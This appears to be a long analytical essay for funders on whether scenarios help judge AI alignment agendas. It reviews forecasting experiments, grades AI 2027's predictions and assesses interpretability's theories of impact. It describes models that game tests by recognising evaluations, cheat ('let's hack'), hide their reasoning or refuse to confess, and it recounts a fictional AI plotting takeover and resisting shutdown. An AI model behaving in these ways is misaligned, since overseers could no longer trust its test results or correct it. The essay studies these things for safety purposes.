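Scenarios can make people perform worse even when people find them helpful. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, said how confident they were, and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language. An optimistic scenario might praise a phone's features, and a pessimistic one might describe a dispute with a supplier.

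The researchers generated the demand figures themselves, as random variation around 125 units, so they knew the best possible forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average. Those with mild scenarios missed it by 24 and those with strong ones by 23, while a commercial forecasting program missed it by 11. Students with scenarios also made worse production plans, with expected sales of 628 units for mild scenarios and 643 for strong ones, compared with 665 without scenarios.

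All the groups were overconfident. Their answers implied that demand typically varied by about five or six units, when the true figure was 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the others. Reading about two opposite futures did not significantly change their overconfidence. Goodwin and colleagues also cite a 1987 study by Schnaars and Topol in which scenarios made people more confident in sales forecasts but no more accurate.

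The scenarios seem to have done harm by strengthening people's tendency to read too much into the last point when they forecast from a graph. If demand had just risen, the students apparently believed the optimistic scenario, which fitted the rise, and discounted the pessimistic one. If demand had just fallen, they did the reverse. Similarly, a funder who reads an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in the week that a laboratory catches a model hiding its goals could give too much weight to the pessimistic one.

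Even so, the students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5. This is a good reason to distrust studies in which people rate their own decisions, and surveys in which managers say that scenarios helped their company.

But the experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because the stories contained no information about demand. The students should have ignored them but had no way of knowing that. A real dispute with a supplier would have been worth taking into account. An assessor of alignment research has the same problem, since a scenario that is informative about the future may look just like one that isn't.

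### What training in scenarios did for forecasters

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran the largest experiment, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), and scored forecasts against real events. It was part of a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In the first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

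Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. It also included the rule about totals of 100% mentioned earlier and warned against overpredicting change and building incoherent scenarios. The probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

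Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome:

B = Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores run from 0, the best, to 2. The Metaculus figure of 0.207 mentioned earlier counts only one of the two outcomes, so it has to be doubled for comparison.

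Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 50%, and 0.60 by saying 100%.

These were the average scores in the first year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
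|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
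| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did best. A simple average of each group's nine scores, where lower is better, gives 0.36 for no training, 0.34 for scenario training and 0.31 for probability training. Scenario training therefore improved scores by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. Trained forecasters were also less overconfident than untrained ones, though every group was overconfident to some extent.

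Scenario training helped most in the first week of a question, when it improved the average score by about 9%, compared with only about 1% in the middle two weeks. Perhaps imagining more possibilities is most useful when there is little news. This is mildly encouraging for alignment, where assessors have to judge agendas years before most of the relevant evidence arrives.

But learning to avoid the pitfalls of scenarios is different from taking part in a day-long scenario exercise. When Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about Canada without warning them of these pitfalls, their probabilities rose until they added up to more than 100%. Mellers and colleagues also dropped scenario training in the second year, in favour of the methods that had worked best, so nobody knows whether its benefit would have lasted. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the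 forecasters saw their scores, but people assessing alignment agendas can't get that feedback.

A method can be better on average and still do worse on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Training improved forecasts over many questions, but on this one trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

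### Does asking for "plausible" futures stretch the imagination?

Scenario planners usually ask for futures that are plausible rather than probable, hoping people will think beyond what they already expect. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether this choice of word makes any difference. They showed 264 people diagrams of what might drive COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. Depending on the group, they then asked for a "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low value about six months to a year ahead.

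The typical UK house cost about £264,000 at the time. The gap between people's high and low values averaged about £75,000 for "probable", £90,000 for "plausible" and £190,000 for "surprising". "Surprising" also produced the widest ranges for COVID-19 deaths, while the other two words did not differ significantly. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

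A wide range isn't necessarily a good one, since any range will contain the truth if it is wide enough. The participants also weren't experts. All of them saw the diagrams, so the experiment compares instructions and doesn't test whether using scenarios is better than not using them. But it suggests that a funder who asks for plausible scenarios about AI may get little more than what the writers already thought likely.

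More tests of this kind would help. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* describes 13 ways to study such exercises, modelled on how medical researchers evaluate treatments. But none of the four articles in the 2026 journal issue that Chermack and colleagues introduced is an experiment. They are a case study, an analysis of company reports and proposals about method. Several papers on AI in scenario planning did not pass that journal's review, though the editors hope to see more work on the subject. A language model can write 20 scenarios about an agenda in a minute. Those scenarios might help an assessor notice neglected possibilities, or they might only raise the assessor's confidence, as similar text did for Kuhn and Sniezek's students.

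### One scenario or several?

The studies differ as much in what they measured as in what they found:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Before and after, no control group | Wider ranges around forecasts |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 psychology students | No scenario, one or two | More confidence after any scenario |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 management students | Scenarios or traditional strategy tools | Less framing bias, better self-rated decisions |
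| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts in three workshops | Before and after, no control group | No change in average confidence, more flexible choices |
| Mellers and colleagues | 1,593 volunteer forecasters | Scenario training, probability training or none, at random | Probability training most accurate, then scenario training |
| Bodin and colleagues | 170 employees and 44 others | Before and after, non-random comparison group | More intuitive and less rational self-described style |
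| Gong and colleagues | People managing an imaginary fishery | Scenarios or forecasts | More robust choices |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 68 business students | Two scenarios or none, at random | Worse forecasts and production plans, no less overconfidence |
| Parolin and colleagues | 11 employees and 36 students | Scenarios or none, partly at random | No significant difference |
| Derbyshire and colleagues | 264 people online | Three wordings of the question | Wider ranges for "surprising" values |

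Judging an agenda by a single scenario looks risky. A funder might ask only whether the hidden-goal test would help Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast. If the funder reacts as the port's experts did, concluding that the test would help Magma will improve their opinion of the test in general, even though they have learned nothing about how likely Magma's situation is.

Using several scenarios is probably better for choosing between options. The federal agency's experts became more willing to keep their options open, and the people managing the fishery paid more attention to what could go wrong. A funder who sees the hidden-goal test do harm in one of three scenarios might fund it on the condition that companies don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

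Using several scenarios won't necessarily make the funder less confident in the verdict, though. Kuhn and Sniezek's students were as confident with two conflicting scenarios as with one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* even reports experiments in which people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen its opposite. A mildly hopeful future may look better next to a catastrophic one than it would alone.

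Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would help funders most. Some people would judge a set of options in one scenario, others would judge the same options in several, and researchers would compare both groups' choices with a known right answer. Until someone runs it, the safest way to report a judgment made in one scenario is as a conditional, such as "the test would help if alignment is moderately hard and companies have three months to run it." Somebody still has to estimate how likely those conditions are, and in the tournament, 45 minutes of probability training prepared people better for that kind of question than 45 minutes of scenario training.

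## How have published AI scenarios fared against events?

Few AI scenarios contain enough dates and figures to check later. Two that do are "What 2026 looks like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Both cover safety research as well as AI progress, so a funder may be tempted to treat a good record on AI progress as evidence about safety research.

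### Writing the future one year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. Where nothing seemed plausible, he wrote down the best option he could think of. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

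For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method with more help, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI systems speed up AI research so much from 2027 that these trends stop being a good guide. An AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, and by December one is much better than any human at every cognitive task. They thought the progress of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

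They also thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of roughly human ability to arrive, but their median dates were later, so if it arrives in 2029, that alone won't show they were badly calibrated.

Writing a scenario forwards can also bias it towards short timelines. Suppose each of four steps will most likely take three months but takes five on average, because long delays are more common than large time savings. A scenario that uses the most likely duration for each step will finish in 12 months, while the average total is 20.

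### The 2021 scenario

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's predictions had all been right, then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive.

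Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with Kokotajlo in more detail. Kokotajlo had predicted training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue in 2023 to cover them. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. But he expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it got worse. He expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in maths, coding and web research. And he expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into political camps, each with its own technology.

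Most of the successful predictions were about the next technical step. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people could obviously do with existing technology, and that he was partly lucky with the exact years. The biggest failure was in predicting what governments, political parties and companies would do with AI. This matters for any theory of impact that depends on a company responding to a warning.

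The record is impressive, but it's hard to say how impressive. Many of the predictions had no numbers, and two of the people judging them were Kokotajlo and a later co-author. The scenario is also known partly because it did well. If 20 people had written such stories in 2021, the best one would probably look prescient now even if none of the writers had special skill.

### AI 2027 so far

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each measure they compared the real pace of change with the pace in the story, so a change that took twice as long as they had written would score 50%. These are some of the results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

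| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| A lead of 3–9 months over rivals | 0–2 months between the top American companies |
| AI agents that struggle to win widespread use | Correct |

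Averaged by category, progress on the numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the authors preferred the first method because seven of the predictions concern computing power. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. Some of these were easy to get right, and the authors admit that one passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it.

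The choice of baseline can determine whether the same progress counts as on time or a third too slow. One measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error.

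*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, was more generous. It concluded in autumn 2025 that the real world was only about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. The prediction for the software test can't have been fulfilled by then, because the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

AI 2027's authors don't appear to have graded their predictions for 2026 yet. Several are political, such as a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington and a Chinese decision to start nationalising AI research.

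### The timeline model and its revisions

The authors' forecasts have changed direction since publication. They moved later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

According to the *AI Futures Project* entry in a wiki about Alexander's blog, the writer titotal has criticised the project's timeline model, and the project has replied. The entry also includes a defence of the project's changing forecasts: the team redid its calculations, got different results and said so.

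By August 2026 the team described "huge weaknesses" in one part of its method, which extended the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete until AI could replace a company's human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any would. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should keep accelerating.

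A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, the length doubles every five months, and replacing programmers takes 1,000-hour tasks. That is about ten doublings, or 50 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 33 months. The total time for all future doublings is then:

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

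On the accelerating curve, AI can do tasks of any length after 50 months, even if it starts from one-second tasks. The result therefore depends largely on the assumption about acceleration, and a few years of data may not be enough to test it. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow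 down.

Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They acknowledged this quickly. Either their model was badly wrong about the most important quantity in the scenario, or METR's estimate is too high. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the story, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress is roughly 1.45 times as fast. If the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, the real world is still behind the story.

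Others have revised their views since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also includes a section on the many sceptics.

### How other forecasters did

AI 2027 was somewhat too fast for 2025, but most other forecasts were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that AI had a significant chance of reaching roughly human ability by 2030. Many readers accused the article of repeating company hype, but its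 figures for the end of 2026, which extrapolated existing trends, also turned out to be too cautious.

This makes it harder to dismiss AI 2027 as hype. But the forecasts in Todd's review all cover the same 18 months, so they don't provide many independent tests. Progress was fast in that period, so anyone who tends to predict fast progress will look accurate. The results also depend on the measure. In a survey about AI in 2025, forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue by about half but overestimated the year-end score on the software test, predicting 88%.

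In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to establish anyone's calibration. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts could leave a funder without the most important estimate, the agenda's counterfactual impact.

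### Events and the effects of safety work

These scenarios contain two kinds of claims. Some are about events, such as a test score, a company's revenue or a committee vote, and we can eventually check them. Others are about what safety work changes, and to check those we would need to know what would have happened without the work.

In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier thinks this certainly happened in 2025. The prediction was right about what safety researchers would do, but a funder can't use it to judge whether those experiments made a catastrophe any less likely.

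AI 2027 makes the second kind of claim through its two endings, which diverge in October 2027. By then the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Probes of Agent-4's internal states suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' concerns, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, with disastrous results for humanity. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control.

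A test like the hidden-goal one therefore works equally well in both endings. Whether it saves anyone depends on the committee's vote, which would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds.

### What separates the two endings

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander emphasises how the AIs communicate. In the bad ending, they think and talk to each other in "neuralese", streams of numbers that no human can read. In the good ending, OpenBrain makes its AIs reason in English and monitors what they write, so they can't plot together while they help invent better alignment techniques.

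The company cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They then build Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in readable English. They try many training methods, check the results by reading the AI's reasoning, and produce an aligned successor, Safer-2, by January 2028. Later models are too advanced for humans to read, so each one's predecessor has to oversee it.

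Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain can accept the slower pace because the US president forces its American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. So the technical plan works partly because of a political decision that alignment researchers don't control.

The real world hasn't reached this point, so the evidence on these assumptions is indirect:

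| Assumption in the good ending | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Questioning exposes a deceptive AI | Mixed, since the tools in *AuditBench* helped much less with some models trained harder not to confess |
| Agent-4 lets the company shut it down | None directly, though the scenario's own publisher thinks it might resist |
| Readable reasoning gives plots away | OpenAI caught a model cheating partly because it had written "let's hack" |
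| Researchers find a training method that works within about three months | None, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI of this kind |
| The leader can slow down without losing the race | The top American companies were much closer together in early 2026 than in the story |
| The United States and China avoid war and make a deal | No verified slowdown by July 2026, when the authors were calling for one |

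The OpenAI example shows that written reasoning can reveal cheating when the model doesn't try to hide it, but it leaves open what a much more capable model would write if it knew humans were reading.

Of the findings, the closeness of the race probably fits the good ending least well. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a follow-up story that unfolds very differently because two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain and Agent-4 resists the shutdown. In a close race, a company that slows down loses its lead sooner, but the government also has more reason to act on the whole industry at once.

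The authors now recommend a political course quite different from their good ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their July plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors gave this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it did.

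*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the scenario as a whole but calls only the racing ending realistic. It finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The *AI 2027* team acknowledges that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, in a statement quoted in *AI 202x*, a later scenario by another writer.

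The two endings also came from different methods. The racing ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next, and the other came from looking for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. The second method is close to the kind of writing Kokotajlo had complained about in 2021, in which the ending is chosen first. It's a reasonable way to search for a theory of victory, but the successful predictions came from repeatedly asking what would happen next.

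### How much the record supports the safety claims

Suppose every prediction in AI 2027 up to September 2027 comes true. Both endings follow from those events, so the events can't tell us which ending is more realistic. Let R be the claim that readable reasoning would let researchers align the next AI, and E the events that have come true. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of R after E = odds of R before E × P(E | R) / P(E | not R)

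OpenAI's revenue in 2025 would have been about the same whether or not R is true, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

The record can still support R indirectly, by showing that the authors have good judgment. Suppose a funder starts out 50% sure that the authors are unusually good judges of AI, and their record raises this to 90%. If good judges are right about claims like R 60% of the time and other people 50%, the funder's confidence in R rises from 55% to 59%. The increase would be larger if skill at predicting AI progress carried over strongly to alignment, but the 2021 scenario gives some reason to doubt this, since Kokotajlo's skill at predicting technology didn't carry over to propaganda.

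Waiting to see whether the ending comes true may not settle the matter either, because the scenario could change what happens. Alexander hopes that developers who consider neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. If they do, and choose English instead, the racing ending may prove wrong because developers heeded its warning.

The scenario claims that can be checked against events are most useful for assessing the parts of a theory of impact that depend on dates and competitors, such as how long the hidden-goal test can take to develop and run. A funder can reasonably use AI 2027's record to shorten the project's deadline, but still needs separate evidence that the test detects hidden goals and that a company would act on the result.

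## How did scenario-based arguments for interpretability research hold up?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. Its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the model's computations in full. In 2022, Neel Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which contains 19 arguments for how this research could help. Few alignment agendas have such an early record of what their supporters expected, and by the end of 2026 some of the arguments could be compared with events.

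Nanda spent one to three hours on the list and gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But several entries can be written as chains of steps, and three of them have since had at least one step tested.

### Three routes to impact

One route was to audit models for deception, much as in the invented hidden-goal agenda. Nanda thought this needed far less than a full understanding of a model, and saw it as an option if interpretability turned out harder than he hoped.

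1. Deception leaves a recognisable trace inside a model.
2. Researchers can find the trace in a leading model, even when nothing the model writes gives it away.
3. They can tell it apart from harmless thoughts, such as considering a lie and rejecting it.
4. If the audit finds deception, the company holds the model back.
5. The delay leads to a safer model, and no rival releases a dangerous one in the meantime.

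Nanda also hoped that interpretability would help to predict how future systems behave, by finding something like scientific laws. His example was induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. They appear abruptly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities suddenly. For predicting failures, the steps would be:

1. Researchers find regularities in how models work.
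2. The regularities still hold in larger and later models.
3. Researchers use them to predict a particular failure before anyone has seen it.
4. Developers prepare for the failure or change their training to avoid it.

The entry at the top of the list was that interpretability could speed up the rest of alignment research by giving it better feedback:

1. A model misbehaves, and researchers find the cause inside it.
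2. They learn something that its behaviour alone wouldn't have told them.
3. They use this to design a better remedy.
4. The remedy works in new situations, and arrives sooner than it would have without interpretability.

A small discussion group rated all 19 arguments. Feedback ranked first, auditing for deception second and prediction seventh. Nanda warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously.

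### What critics expected to go wrong

Rohin Shah, commenting on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, accepted that an interpretability audit might work but doubted that it would change the outcome. Shah argued that a model the audit finds safe would have been safe anyway, and that if the audit finds a model deadly, the company doesn't release it but somebody else destroys the world with a similar model. Shah was more hopeful about using interpretability during training to stop deception from developing.

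How much an audit helps depends heavily on whether a rival releases a dangerous model too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and an audit catches half of the models that would cause one. The audit prevents a catastrophe in 10% of futures if nobody else builds a dangerous model. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in 80% of those futures, the figure falls to 2%.

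In March 2023 Shah added that the comment had undersold auditing, because companies that know a rival audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so be less inclined to race. One commenter pointed out that an audit directly helps only if the company understands the problem well enough to fix it, because training the same kind of model again will probably give the same result. Another suspected that companies would ignore anything short of a clear plan to kill many people, or would train the model until the warnings stopped and then release it.

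In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected both prediction and auditing for deception, on the grounds that interpretability mostly explains behaviour after the fact and has little predictive use. He warned readers of the post that he had deliberately erred on the side of making his claims too strong. In a debate the following month, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, he opened by claiming that auditing for deception was out of reach.

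The most popular reply came from Richard Ngo, who thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so a list of foreseeable benefits will leave out some of the largest. He may well be right, but the argument applies to any sufficiently exploratory agenda. A funder who accepts it still has to choose among such agendas, presumably by judging how good the science is.

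*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, is more precise about the burden on a critic like Segerie, who has to show that interpretability wouldn't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of worlds. A defender can therefore rely on plausible assumptions drawn from current models and set exceptional cases aside. That is fair, but both sides are still left arguing about which worlds are typical, and in 2023 there was little evidence to settle that question.

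After Segerie's post, Nanda reviewed the list and thought its main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, still basically stood. He largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's responses to the criticism. He also thought it was better to have several possible routes in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory of change.

### Away from full reverse-engineering

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI progress as impossible to stop but possible to steer. He argues that people need to see inside models because training may produce deception that is hard to detect from outside. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which gave the auditing route a target date.

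Five months later Nanda, who by then worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, was much less hopeful about the field's most ambitious goal. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that this vision was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

Nanda's team explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering and now chose problems whose solutions might directly help advanced AI go well. It would test its progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and try the simplest methods first.

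The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain why. These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and measured progress by how few features the tools needed to reproduce the original activity and how accurately they did so. The scores improved, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says it was unclear what a better score meant. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a detector built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The tools also did poorly at making models forget things, though they did help researchers discover things they hadn't been looking for.

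Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts they don't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise.

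So the two teams changed how they hoped to reach the goals on Nanda's list more than they changed the goals. By December 2026 the three routes stood roughly as follows:

| Route | Steps with good support | Steps that failed or are in doubt | Untested steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing for deception | Finding unspoken thoughts in a leading model | Finding what a model has learned to conceal | Holding back a model, and rivals not releasing a dangerous one |
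| Predicting failures | Finding regularities in how models work | Predicting a failure before anyone sees it | Developers acting on the prediction |
| Feedback to alignment research | Learning something that behaviour didn't show | Arriving at remedies sooner than other methods do | Remedies based on internal causes working in new situations |

### What audits found

The best-known success came in 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

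The model might not misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have changed other things too. But the result showed that the 0% score was wrong, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

None of Nanda's 19 arguments describes quite this use. In his arguments, auditors look for misalignment inside the model, whereas Lindsey's team used the model's internals to repair a behavioural test. This gives Ngo some support, since one of the field's most useful results came from a use that his list did not include.

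By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its pre-release model assessments. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model describes some of its internal activity in writing, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

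Nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new direction, objects that the tool's descriptions can include made-up thoughts that match what an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also found that AI investigators with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

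This is good evidence that researchers can find some of a leading model's unstated thoughts, so Segerie was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody would get even this far. It is weaker evidence that they can find deception, because a model that notices a test may not intend to deceive anyone. One commenter on Nanda's list also noted that even an aligned AI would probably consider deceiving its developers in some situations, so an auditor should look for an active plan to deceive.

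A model that is trying to hide something will be harder to interpret. Nanda argued in 2022 that even a very sophisticated deceiver gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to someone inspecting them, and compared it to a person whose mind is being read by aliens. A commenter thought the comparison was backwards, and that a superhuman AI would be more like an adult whose mind is being read by five-year-olds. The *AuditBench* results partly support both views, since tools helped overall but much less with some models trained harder not to confess. However, those models had small, planted secrets, and no experiment can yet include a superhuman deceiver.

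Anthropic released both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so neither audit shows what the company would do if it found a problem serious enough to stop a launch. Shah's objection about rivals is also untested.

### Predictions that came too late

Interpretability researchers hoped from early on that their work would warn of failures in advance. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse-engineering might "perhaps even" help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

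Researchers have found regularities, such as the sudden appearance of induction heads. But nobody seems to have published a case of using one to predict a particular safety failure before it showed up in a model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was a surprise, and interpretability helped only after the tests had stopped working.

The decline of written reasoning as a safeguard is another example. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend in the institute's pre-release tests. In each case people noticed the change by testing new models, and interpretability is now part of the proposed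 response.

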